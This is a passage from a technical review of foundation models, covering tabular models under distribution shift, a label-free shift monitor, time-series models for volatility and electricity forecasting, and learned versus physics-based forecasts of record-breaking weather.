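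The home-equity result is the least precise. It rests on 278 familiar test cases, so an AUROC of about 0.72 has a standard error of at least 0.03, which is as large as many of the losses in AUROC. AUROC is also a poor measure of harm on this dataset. If the share of borrowers who repay changes, a model can still rank borrowers as well as before even though its probabilities have all become too high or too low, as happened in Ebrahim's sepsis data.

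An average score can also hide poor performance on one group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested TabPFN on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. With labelled rows from the same state, TabPFN scored 79.6 on average and 66.8 on the lowest-scoring group. With labelled rows from another state, it scored 78.2 and 64.2. Changing the state lowered the average by only 1.4 points, and most of the gap between the average and the lowest-scoring group was already present with rows from the same state.

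But scores fell much more in one case than these averages suggest. In Massachusetts, replacing local labels with Arizona's lowered the average score from 83.0 to 78.0 and the worst group's score from 77.0 to 61.6. Adapting the model can help. The better of the paper's two adapted versions raised the worst group's score between states to 76.9 and the overall average slightly to 79.2.

### Detecting a harmful shift without labels

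Monitors such as D3M warn of a harmful shift by testing how easily a network can be made to disagree with its own predictions. They work on a network trained for one task. A tabular foundation model uses the same parameters for every task, and training a second copy would be far too expensive. Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom also developed D3M, therefore designed a monitor called CALD that changes only the output layers. It works as follows:

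1. The analyst gives the model its usual labelled rows and sets aside some other labelled cases as anchors.
2. The model predicts the outcome of each case in a new, unlabelled batch, and the analyst records these predictions.
3. The analyst trains the output layers for 50 short steps. The training rewards correct answers on the anchors and answers that differ from the recorded ones on the new batch.
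4. The analyst measures the loss on the anchors and restores the original output layers.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the training in step 3 minimises this sum:

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i=1}^{n_a}\log q(y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{j=1}^{n_b}\log\bigl(1-q(\hat y_j\mid x_j)\bigr)$$

The first term is the loss on the $n_a$ anchors, whose true outcomes $y_i$ are known. The second term falls as the model's predictions on the $n_b$ new cases move away from its recorded predictions $\hat y_j$.

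If the new cases resemble the anchors, any change that reverses the answers on the new batch also worsens the answers on the anchors, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new cases are different, the output layers can change their answers on the batch without disturbing those on the anchors. The anchor loss then falls, so an unusually low loss is a warning sign that the new cases differ from the anchors.

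To find out what counts as unusual, the analyst first runs the procedure on $K$ batches of familiar cases. CALD raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of those results. When the new batch is also familiar, the chance of a false alarm is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{1}{K+1}$$

This is because the new loss is then equally likely to have any rank among all $K+1$ losses. With $K=50$ and $\alpha=5\%$, the formula gives 7.0%. The exact rule raises an alarm only if the new loss is among the lowest three of 51, which has a 5.9% probability. A hospital that checked one batch a day could still expect up to 21 false alarms a year.

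The guarantee holds only if the analyst fixes all the settings in advance. In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate partly using known shifted data, so the guarantee doesn't cover those results. A fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average, and its false-alarm rate on unshifted data stayed close to the bound.

### How well the monitor works

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, using batches of 128 cases. Seven were ordinary tables, and the rest were images or texts that another foundation model had converted to numbers. The researchers called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. The table averages the published rates within each of these two groups.

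| Monitor | Alarm on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICLv2 | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN-2.5 | 77% | 47% |
| Drop in confidence in the top answer | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on gradients | 76% | 64% |
| MMD, a test for any change in the inputs | 94% | 17% |

CALD with TabICLv2 performs best overall, but only modestly better than tracking the model's confidence. With TabPFN-2.5, CALD missed more harmful shifts than the confidence check and was about as likely to raise an alarm on harmless ones. The comparison with the confidence check is rough because Nguyen and colleagues give one set of figures for it rather than one for each model. They suggest that CALD works better with TabICLv2 because TabICLv2's output layers are about ten times larger.

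Results also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On tumour slides from unfamiliar hospitals, CALD detected the shift every time with TabICLv2 but only 19% of the time with TabPFN-2.5. On bank marketing data, it almost always raised an alarm, although the researchers classed the shift as harmless. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just under the cut-off, but many users would want to know about a drop of that size. The alarms on diabetes readmission data are harder to defend because accuracy had risen by 2.3 points.

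Some false alarms are unavoidable for a monitor of this kind. CALD responds to any change in the mix of cases, including an influx of patients whose outcomes the model predicts well. But Nguyen and colleagues prove that accuracy depends only on the cases the model gets wrong, so a shift lowers accuracy only if it brings in more of those cases. They conclude that no monitor based on inputs alone can perfectly separate harmful from harmless shifts.

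The paper also acknowledges limits to its main theorem, which states that the anchor loss will be lower on shifted data. The theorem holds only for severe shifts, in which the new cases barely overlap with the familiar ones, and none of the ten datasets checked met its condition. The paper therefore reports a substitute test of whether the two training goals conflicted less on shifted data, as the theory requires. They did on nine of the ten datasets. The two weakest results came from a set of everyday photographs and a small heart-disease dataset, on which CALD's signal was also close to zero. Accuracy on the heart-disease data had fallen by 15.6 points, but CALD detected the shift only 71% of the time, even with a learning rate chosen for that dataset.

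To reduce false alarms, Nguyen and colleagues propose a second signal that estimates the fall in accuracy from the model's confidence:

$$\hat\mu=\text{mean }q(y\mid x)\text{ on the anchors}\;-\;\text{mean }\max_c q(c\mid x)\text{ on the new batch}$$

If the model gives the true outcomes of the anchors an average probability of 85% and its average confidence on the new batch is 75%, the estimated fall is 10 points. An alarm requires both a low anchor loss and a large estimated fall, so adding the second signal can only remove alarms. This signal works only if the model's probabilities remain calibrated on the shifted data, which nobody can check without labels.

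With TabICLv2, CALD detected the shifts on tumour slides and heart-disease data about as often as D3M did. With TabPFN-2.5, it did much worse than D3M on the slides. CALD also used batches of 128 cases, compared with D3M's 50, so these results don't show that tabular foundation models are easier to monitor than specialist networks. Like D3M, CALD needs access to the model's parameters. A hospital that runs its own copy of TabICLv2 can therefore run CALD itself, but one that sends its tables to a vendor's server depends on the vendor to run it. Neither monitor can detect a shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

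## Forecasts of market volatility and electricity demand

Forecasters always predict a time later than their data cover, so they routinely use the temporal split that only some tabular datasets need. The general models for forecasting are called time-series foundation models, and studies from 2026 tested them on two tasks. The best of them barely beat a four-parameter formula at forecasting how much asset prices will move, but the best at forecasting electricity supply and demand clearly beat trained tree models.

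### How the models forecast a new series

Developers pretrain a time-series foundation model on a huge collection of real and synthetic series from fields such as weather, retail, transport and energy. Most models cut each series into patches of, for example, 32 consecutive measurements and turn each patch into a list of numbers. During pretraining, the network often has to fill in hidden patches from the visible ones, and it learns patterns that many series share, such as daily cycles and a gradual return to the average.

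To forecast a new series, the user supplies its recent values, called the context, and the model's parameters stay fixed. Most models return quantiles for each future step. The outcome should fall below the 90% quantile nine times out of ten, so the 10% and 90% quantiles form an 80% prediction interval. Some models, including Amazon's Chronos-2, also accept covariates, which are related inputs such as weather forecasts and public holidays.

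### Volatility and the formula to beat

Realised volatility measures how much an asset's price moved during a day. To calculate it, analysts square the return over each five-minute interval, add up the squares to get the realised variance $RV_t$, and take the square root to get the volatility $\sigma_t$. A typical American stock has a daily variance of 0.00025, which means a volatility of 1.6% a day or about 25% a year. Investors use volatility forecasts to price options, limit risk and decide how much of an asset to hold.

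Turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, and the effect fades slowly. The heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Corsi introduced in 2009, captures this with averages over the last day, week and month. Log-HAR applies the same idea to logarithms:

$$\log\hat\sigma_{t+1}=c+w_{1}\log\sigma_t+w_{5}\log\bar\sigma_t^{(5)}+w_{22}\log\bar\sigma_t^{(22)}$$

Here $\bar\sigma_t^{(5)}$ and $\bar\sigma_t^{(22)}$ are average volatilities over the last 5 and 22 trading days. The analyst estimates the constant $c$ and the three weights $w$ from the asset's own history. To forecast further ahead, the analyst feeds each day's forecast back into the equation as if it were the latest observation.

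The usual measure of error is the QLIKE loss, which compares the realised variance with the forecast variance $\widehat{RV}_t$:

$$L_{\text{QLIKE}}=\frac{RV_t}{\widehat{RV}_t}-\log\frac{RV_t}{\widehat{RV}_t}-1$$

A perfect forecast has a loss of zero. The loss is 0.31 for a forecast of half the realised variance and 0.19 for a forecast of double, so the measure penalises underestimates of risk more heavily than overestimates.

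### Nine foundation models against eight econometric ones

Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, compared eight econometric models with nine foundation models released in 2024 or 2025 and used zero-shot. The data covered 40 American stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The econometric models were re-estimated daily on the latest 1,000 days. Most foundation models received the same 1,000 days as context, but TTM could take only 512.

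The table gives QLIKE relative to Log-HAR, averaged over the 50 assets. A figure below 1 beats Log-HAR.

| Model | One day ahead | One week | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |
| HAR without logarithms | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
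| XGBoost, trained on each asset | 1.171 | 1.367 | 1.274 |
| Average of TTM and Log-HAR | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.982 |

TTM was the only foundation model to beat Log-HAR at every horizon. It is the smallest of the nine, with fewer than a million parameters, compared with 200 million for TimesFM 2.5. Its lead is narrow. It beat Log-HAR on 37 of the 50 assets at one day and on 31 or 32 at the longer horizons. The gap between the best and worst foundation models is many times larger than the gap between TTM and Log-HAR, so an investor gains more from choosing the right foundation model than from preferring foundation models in general.

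Much of TTM's lead comes from the average level of its forecasts. Every model predicted too little variance, and QLIKE penalises that heavily, so a model with slightly higher forecasts scores better even if it doesn't follow the market more closely. Brini recalibrated each model by rescaling its forecasts based on its recent errors. Log-HAR then beat TTM at one day and one week, but TTM stayed ahead at one month. A similar correction brought the one-day forecasts of TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and the larger version of Chronos-Bolt to about TTM's original accuracy, but made every model worse at one month. An investor who has a year of past forecasts can therefore improve several weaker models for next-day use.

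Some bad failures also do not show in the averages. On one asset, the foundation model Toto had a weekly forecast loss 6.8 times that of Log-HAR. TTM had no such failure, but its advantage in one-day forecasts came from calm periods. After days of high volatility, when a good forecast matters most, it did no better than Log-HAR.

### What the better forecast is worth

Brini estimated what volatility forecasts are worth to an investor who adjusts a holding every day to keep its annual volatility at 20%. A perfect forecast of the next day's variance would be worth 4% of wealth a year before trading costs. Log-HAR's forecasts are worth 3.54%, and TTM's about 0.02 percentage points more. Switching from Log-HAR to TTM would gain roughly $210 a year on a $1 million portfolio.

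If the investor pays the full bid–ask spread on every trade, TTM's advantage grows to about $2,070, because its forecasts change less from day to day and the investor trades less. But this gain came mostly from stocks, and with the full spread included, TTM did worse than Log-HAR on futures at every horizon.

### Why the average of the two works

The plain average of TTM and Log-HAR matched or beat both models at every horizon. Part of the reason is a property of QLIKE. If two models forecast variances $a$ and $b$, and $h$ is their harmonic mean, then whatever the market does:

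$$\frac{L(a)+L(b)}{2}-L(h)=\log\frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The right-hand side is zero if the forecasts agree and positive otherwise. If one forecast is 20% higher than the other, the gain over the two models' average loss is 0.004, or about 2% of the typical next-day loss of 0.19. The combination also beats the better model if the two models' losses differ by less than twice this gain. Brini averaged the volatilities instead of taking the harmonic mean of the variances, but this diversity term still explains about 90% of the gain.

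The model with the lower loss changed about seven times per asset over the test period, so choosing the model that did better the year before would often have meant using the weaker one. Averaging the two models' forecasts avoids that choice. At the one-day horizon, the average was significantly better than Log-HAR on 35 of the 50 assets, but significantly better than TTM on at most 12.

### The FETS energy benchmark

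*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compared six foundation models with XGBoost and random forests on 54 energy datasets. The datasets cover nine categories, including national electricity demand, car charging and district heating. Most have a measurement every 15 minutes, and the forecasts ran one, two or three days ahead. Every model that accepted weather inputs received weather forecasts that would have been available at the time.

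To compare series in different units, the researchers divided the root mean squared error by the average size of the measurements:

$$\mathrm{NRMSE}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big]}}{\mathrm{mean}\,|y|}$$

Here $y$ is a measurement and $\hat y$ is its forecast. An NRMSE of 0.05 means an error of roughly 5% of the usual level. The table gives median errors for six categories and for all 17,010 experiments. The last column shows the better result from two XGBoost versions.

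| Series | Chronos-2 with covariates | Chronos-2, past values only | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National and industrial demand | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Market prices | 0.308 | 0.331 | 0.462 |
| Wind and solar output | 0.347 | 0.562 | 0.508 |
| Power lines and local grids | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.460 |
| Household demand | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.783 |
| Balancing services | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.55 |
| All experiments | 0.472 | 0.573 | 0.611 |

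TiRex-2, a foundation model with a different architecture, scored 0.474, almost the same as Chronos-2. Random forests scored 0.696. Chronos-2 was significantly better than all the tree methods across the 54 datasets, although the tree methods were trained on each series' full history and Chronos-2 received at most 8,000 steps. Weather inputs account for much of Chronos-2's lead, especially for wind and solar power. XGBoost did better on the ratio of total predicted energy to total actual energy. Logistic regression had a similar advantage over TabPFN-3 in predicting the total number of loan defaults.

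The tree models may have been weaker than a utility's own models. Obermeier and colleagues tuned them on at most 5,000 steps, or about 52 days of quarter-hourly data, before training them on the full history. The standard XGBoost version predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction back in, up to 288 times, so errors can accumulate. The second version predicts many steps at once and did better on some categories but worse overall. The benchmark included no specialist neural networks.

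The fine-tuned Chronos-2 won 18% of the individual experiments, more than any other model, but fine-tuning raised its overall median error to 0.599. The researchers trained it on one series at a time, and they suggest that it overfitted or lost some of what it had learned in pretraining.

### How often the intervals held

Grid operators size their reserves from prediction intervals, so intervals that are too narrow leave them with too little spare capacity. In the FETS benchmark, the tree models' 80% intervals were far too narrow, with median coverage of about 31% for XGBoost and 1% for random forests. Coverage was so low for random forests because the researchers trained each quantile's forest to predict the mean, which made the upper and lower limits nearly the same.

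A conformal correction fixed most of this. It shifted each quantile according to the model's errors on the last 15% of each training set, which had been held out. Coverage rose to 78% for XGBoost and 79% for random forests, while the errors of their central forecasts hardly changed. A utility therefore doesn't have to replace its specialist model just because the intervals are wrong.

Chronos-2 also ranked first on a score calculated across all the quantiles. That ranking used the tree models' uncorrected intervals, which exaggerates Chronos-2's advantage. Correcting the intervals improved XGBoost's median score from 0.672 to 0.567 (lower is better).

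### Demand forecasts with unreliable weather inputs

Forecasts of the next day's electricity demand depend on weather forecasts. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) tests how demand forecasts change as the weather forecasts get worse. It uses hourly demand data from New England, California and an unnamed North American utility. The main specialist model is TimesNet, a convolutional network that detects the strongest cycles in a series and was trained on about three and a half years of local data.

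The researchers added random noise to the future inputs to imitate bad forecasts. They based the standard noise level on the errors of a simple statistical model of each input. The table gives the average percentage error for California, where the inputs were temperatures and the contributions of solar and wind power.

| Future inputs | TimesNet | Chronos-2, zero-shot | Chronos-2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
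| None | 3.08% | 2.72% | 2.55% |
| Exact | 2.40% | 2.47% | 2.13% |
| Half the standard noise | 2.43% | 2.76% | 2.32% |
| Standard noise | 2.50% | 3.25% | 2.60% |
| Five times the standard noise | 3.72% | 5.65% | 3.75% |

In Kaljevic and colleagues' results, fine-tuned Chronos-2 led when the future inputs were exact, but the zero-shot version was slightly behind TimesNet on all three datasets. At the standard level of noise, TimesNet overtook the fine-tuned version as well. The researchers nevertheless write that Chronos-2 is best both zero-shot and fine-tuned when the future inputs are accurate. Fine-tuning helped much more consistently here than in the FETS benchmark, perhaps because they updated all of the model's parameters and used larger batches.

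At the standard noise level, zero-shot Chronos-2 did worse in California with future inputs than without them. The test gave it accurate past weather and noisy future weather, so nothing in the context showed that the future values were less reliable. Obermeier and colleagues instead put archived weather forecasts in the context, so a model can infer how closely demand or solar output followed them. That may be why real weather forecasts helped so much in their benchmark. The artificial noise was also independent from hour to hour, whereas a real forecast that is too warm at noon is often still too warm at three.

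A grid operator can anticipate this kind of failure fairly easily by measuring the recent accuracy of its weather forecasts. When the forecasts get worse, the operator can drop the future inputs or switch to the specialist model.

### Peaks on local power lines

A low-voltage feeder is the last part of the grid before the customer, a line that serves a few dozen homes. Its operator worries mainly about overloads. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested three foundation models and six other models on four-day-ahead forecasts for 200 such feeders.

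Average error is a poor guide to how well a forecast warns of peaks in demand. Suppose that a feeder carries 60 kW for five hours and 120 kW for one, and the operator needs a warning when the load will exceed 100 kW. A forecast that is exact except for predicting 90 kW at the peak has an average error of 5 kW but triggers no warning. A forecast that is 10 kW too high in the other five hours and 5 kW too low at the peak has an average error of about 9 kW but triggers the warning.

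Kaas and colleagues designed a measure based on fuses, which can carry a high current briefly but melt if it lasts. The analyst chooses a duration and a threshold, averages the load over that duration, and checks at each step whether the actual and predicted averages exceed the threshold. The comparison gives a positive predictive value, which falls if the forecast prompts unnecessary interventions, and a sensitivity, which falls if it misses overloads. Operators can apply the test to an upper quantile instead of the central forecast, which catches more peaks but also gives more false warnings.

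The foundation models, Chronos-2 in particular, performed better than the other models in the study. Without the weather inputs, their prediction intervals widened to reflect the greater uncertainty. This matters for safety because operators can see from the wider intervals that they need to keep more capacity in reserve.

The test provides limited evidence about real overloads for two reasons. Loads above a fuse's rating are so rare that the test has to use a much lower threshold, so it covers high loads in general. It also uses weather forecasts made one to three hours ahead, which an operator would not yet have for the fourth day.

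### Why the two tasks differ

One difference is how regular the series are. Obermeier and colleagues measured regularity with spectral entropy. They split each series into waves of different frequencies and calculated the share $p_k$ of its variation that each of the $m$ frequencies explains. Their forecastability index is:

$$\phi=1-\frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{m}p_k\log p_k}{\log m}$$

The index $\phi$ is 1 if a single cycle explains all the variation and 0 if every frequency contributes equally, as in random noise. California's electricity demand scored 0.75, while individual households scored between 0.13 and 0.23 and balancing services between 0.10 and 0.14. Across the datasets, the index had a correlation of about 0.80 with the accuracy of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2.

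The index measures how hard a series is to predict, not which model to choose, but the FETS results suggest the two are linked. Chronos-2 had 27% less error than XGBoost on national and industrial demand and 33% less on market prices, but about the same error on household demand and only 4% less on balancing services. A better model can add little when a series has little structure. A utility can calculate $\phi$ from past data before testing any model, and a low value indicates that every model will often be wrong. A high value is a less reliable guide, because some fine-tuned models failed badly on very regular series.

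Most of the predictable patterns in volatility are simple. At one day ahead, forecasts from Log-HAR, a formula with four parameters, explained 52% of the variation in volatility, and none of the nine foundation models explained more than 54%. Electricity demand follows daily and weekly cycles and also varies with holidays and the weather, so a four-parameter formula can't fully describe it.

How much history a model needs depends on how much it has to learn. A thousand days is plenty for estimating Log-HAR's four parameters but too little for training a flexible network. Brini also trained two neural networks and XGBoost on each asset's 1,000 days, and all three lost to Log-HAR at every horizon. In the energy data, accuracy stopped improving at about 2,000 steps of context, or three weeks. A foundation model can therefore forecast a new solar farm's output within weeks, long before the owner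 has enough data to train a good specialist. This advantage can disappear later, as it did against TimesNet, which had years of local data.

The results also depend on which models the foundation models are compared with. If Brini had compared them only with XGBoost, eight of the nine would have outperformed it in forecasts one day ahead. In the FETS benchmark, foundation models beat tree models, a common automated method, but were compared with no other kind of model. This is weaker evidence than beating the best specialist model for each task.

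### How much pretraining data matters

Zero-shot skill seems to depend on whether pretraining included similar series. The clearest evidence comes from two releases of TTM, the first pretrained on series measured at intervals from a minute to an hour and the second on daily series as well. Every version of the earlier release predicted daily volatility worse than the later one, at every context length. Brini also cites Rahimikia and colleagues, who found in 2025 that general time-series models predicted daily stock returns worse than CatBoost and LightGBM, but that pretraining on financial data improved results substantially.

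A model's ranking in one field is a poor guide to its ranking in another. Moirai 2.0 did worse than Log-HAR at every horizon in the volatility tests, but in the electricity demand tests by Kaljevic and colleagues, it was the best of three foundation models that forecast demand from past demand alone.

Pretraining on data from the same field isn't always necessary, though. The version of TabPFN adapted to time series was trained only on synthetic tables, yet its median error in the FETS benchmark was 0.491, well below XGBoost's. On the energy datasets least likely to have appeared in any model's pretraining data, its error was 0.39, compared with 0.46 for XGBoost. More data from the field doesn't always help either. Fine-tuning TTM and Sundial on American stock volatilities up to 2021 did not consistently improve their forecasts for 2022 to 2026.

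## Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather forecasts matter most to grid operators during heatwaves, cold spells and storms worse than any on record. The training data of a model that learns from past weather contains no such event in the affected location, and researchers disagree about whether the model's forecasts fail in these cases.

The dispute involves three kinds of forecaster. Physics simulations solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and the same equations apply when the temperature passes an old record. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading simulations, which include a single high-resolution forecast called HRES and an ensemble of 50 runs from slightly different starting conditions. Learned weather models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, are specialist models trained on decades of past weather. Aurora is a domain foundation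 model that Microsoft fine-tuned for several tasks, including forecasting air quality and ocean waves. Most of the evidence on records compares physics simulations with learned models that forecast only weather, so it bears more on how well models extrapolate than on how a model's breadth affects its forecasts.

### Where physics did better

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi, a model from Shanghai. The researchers counted a temperature or wind speed in 2020 as a record if it was more extreme than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which the learned models had also trained. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record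 is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many.

Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models also predicted too few records. The further a temperature went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated how extreme it was. They tended to make errors on the same events, so agreement among them isn't strong evidence that a forecast is right.

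Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly, as Tandon (2026) reported in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*.

### Why an average forecast misses records

Part of the explanation is how developers train these models. Many learned models give a single value, and training minimises its squared error. If the future temperature $Y$ is uncertain, the expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is:

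$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-Y)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\big(x-\mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2$$

The expected squared error is lowest when $x$ is the average of the possible temperatures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that Thursday will reach either 36°C or 42°C, with equal probability, and the record is 40°C. The best forecast by this measure is 39°C, which predicts no record despite a 50% chance of one. Aurora's developers used absolute error instead, which favours the median and has a similar effect.

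Errors that grow with the size of the record don't prove that a model's predictions are capped. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues point out in *Beyond the record* (2026) that even an ideal forecast of the average would show this pattern, because the analyst has selected cases in which the weather turned out unusually extreme.

But averaging alone can't explain why HRES had smaller errors on record days. Suppose that a physics run $X$ is a random draw from the possible futures, which have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Whatever temperature $y$ then occurs, the run's expected squared error is:

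$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

Even on record days, a randomly chosen run has a larger squared error, on average, than the average forecast. If half the runs for Thursday forecast 36°C and half forecast 42°C, the average forecast is 39°C. If Thursday then reaches 42°C, the average forecast has a squared error of 9. A random run has a squared error of either 0 or 36, with equal probability, for an average of 18.

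HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have had more information about the next few days, when its lead was largest. It may also be biased towards extremes, since in a later test on 2022 data it predicted 52% more heat records than occurred.

The choice of reference data also affects the ranking for temperature records. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against its own starting conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against each reference. On heat and cold records two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against its own starting conditions. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so the wind result is the more secure part of the original finding.

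### How the choice of days changes the ranking

A test that covers only record-breaking days does not count false alarms, so a model that predicted extreme heat every day would do well on it. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues discuss the problem and report measures that do count false alarms. HRES still led on those measures.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three learned models, including Aurora, on the weather of 2022. The table converts the reported error rates into counts per 1,000 records that occurred, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

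| Records | HRES | GraphCast | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 531 caught, 990 false alarms | 301 caught, 298 false alarms | 268 caught, 112 false alarms |
| Cold | 513 caught, 432 false alarms | 303 caught, 178 false alarms | 353 caught, 101 false alarms |
| Wind | 377 caught, 617 false alarms | 87 caught, 187 false alarms | 98 caught, 55 false alarms |

On record days alone, HRES generally had the lowest squared error. On a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, Aurora generally did best, and HRES did worst at longer lead times. The weighted error penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, so it isn't neutral either. For heat, HRES caught 263 more records than Aurora but raised 878 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing one record does more harm than about 3.3 false alarms.

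A forecaster can also change this balance by issuing a warning when Aurora predicts a temperature just below the record. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about coming records and differed mainly in calibration. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), recalibrated every model in the same way and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings. It fitted the recalibration to the test data, so its scores show the best the models could achieve.

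### Scoring a range of outcomes

Probabilistic models avoid the problem of the single average by giving many possible outcomes. The usual measure for them is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the temperature that occurs, then:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1[y\le z]\big)^2\,dz$$

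For each $z$, the squared term is the Brier score for whether the temperature stays at or below $z$. The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible threshold, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only thresholds above a chosen level $t$, such as the old record:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_t(F,y)=\int_{t}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1[y\le z]\big)^2\,dz$$

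Suppose the record is 40°C and, in a certain weather pattern, the temperature reaches 42°C on 20% of days and 38°C on the rest. A calibrated forecast gives those probabilities, while an alarmist one always predicts 42°C.

| Days scored | Honest, CRPS | Alarmist, CRPS | Honest, weighted | Alarmist, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record days | 2.56 | 0 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Other days | 0.16 | 4.00 | 0.08 | 2.00 |
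| All days | 0.64 | 3.20 | 0.32 | 1.60 |

The alarmist forecast is perfect on record days but five times worse overall. The weighted score emphasizes extremes without favoring exaggerated forecasts, as long as the analyst sets the threshold in advance and includes every day.

### Probabilistic models on record heat

Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic learned models to have similar trouble with records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on data from 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*. Both models forecast record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble in every region and at every lead time from 12 hours to five days. The table also includes ECMWF's ensemble after a standard statistical correction.

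| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Actual records for each one predicted | Records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The learned models were also much better calibrated. ECMWF's ensemble predicted too few heat records, and the correction made it predict too many. In July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded the forecasts from all 50 of the ensemble's runs, even those made 12 hours earlier.

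These results again depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues used HRES's starting conditions, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. On measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which are a more independent check, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. The learned models' lead on record heat is therefore probably real, but smaller than the main comparison suggests.

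Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's, using ERA5 as the reference. They started with the threshold at the record and moved it further out in steps based on how much each place's monthly extremes vary from year to year. For heat two days ahead, the learned models' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's at the record and 55% to 62% better two standard deviations beyond it.

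That growing lead is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it looks. Only 28 cases exceeded the heat record by that much, and three of the four learned models did worse on them than ECMWF's ensemble. They still scored better overall because the ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The evidence is stronger for extreme cold, where all four learned models did better than the ensemble on the 203 cases that occurred. For wind, only one of the four still beat the ensemble ten days ahead at the highest threshold.

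Learned models therefore don't generally fail once the temperature passes a local record. But a local record is a milder distribution shift than weather that has no precedent anywhere. A temperature that breaks London's record is ordinary in Delhi, and a global model has learned from both. Wessel and colleagues suggest testing models more directly by retraining them on data without extreme events.

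### Aurora against systems built for one task

Aurora missed heat records about as often as GraphCast did, so there is no sign that its broader training solved the problem. Broader training has clearer benefits on other tasks. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) describes Aurora as a 1.3-billion-parameter model pretrained on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, with a separate version fine-tuned for each task. Each target in the table is one variable at one lead time and, where relevant, one height.

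| Task | Existing system | Aurora's result |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, up to 5 days | CAMS, a European simulation of weather and chemistry | level or better on 74% of targets |
| Ocean waves, up to 10 days | ECMWF's wave model | level or better on 86% of targets |
| Tropical cyclone tracks, up to 5 days | official forecasts from seven centres | better on all targets |
| High-resolution weather, up to 10 days | HRES | better on 92% of targets |

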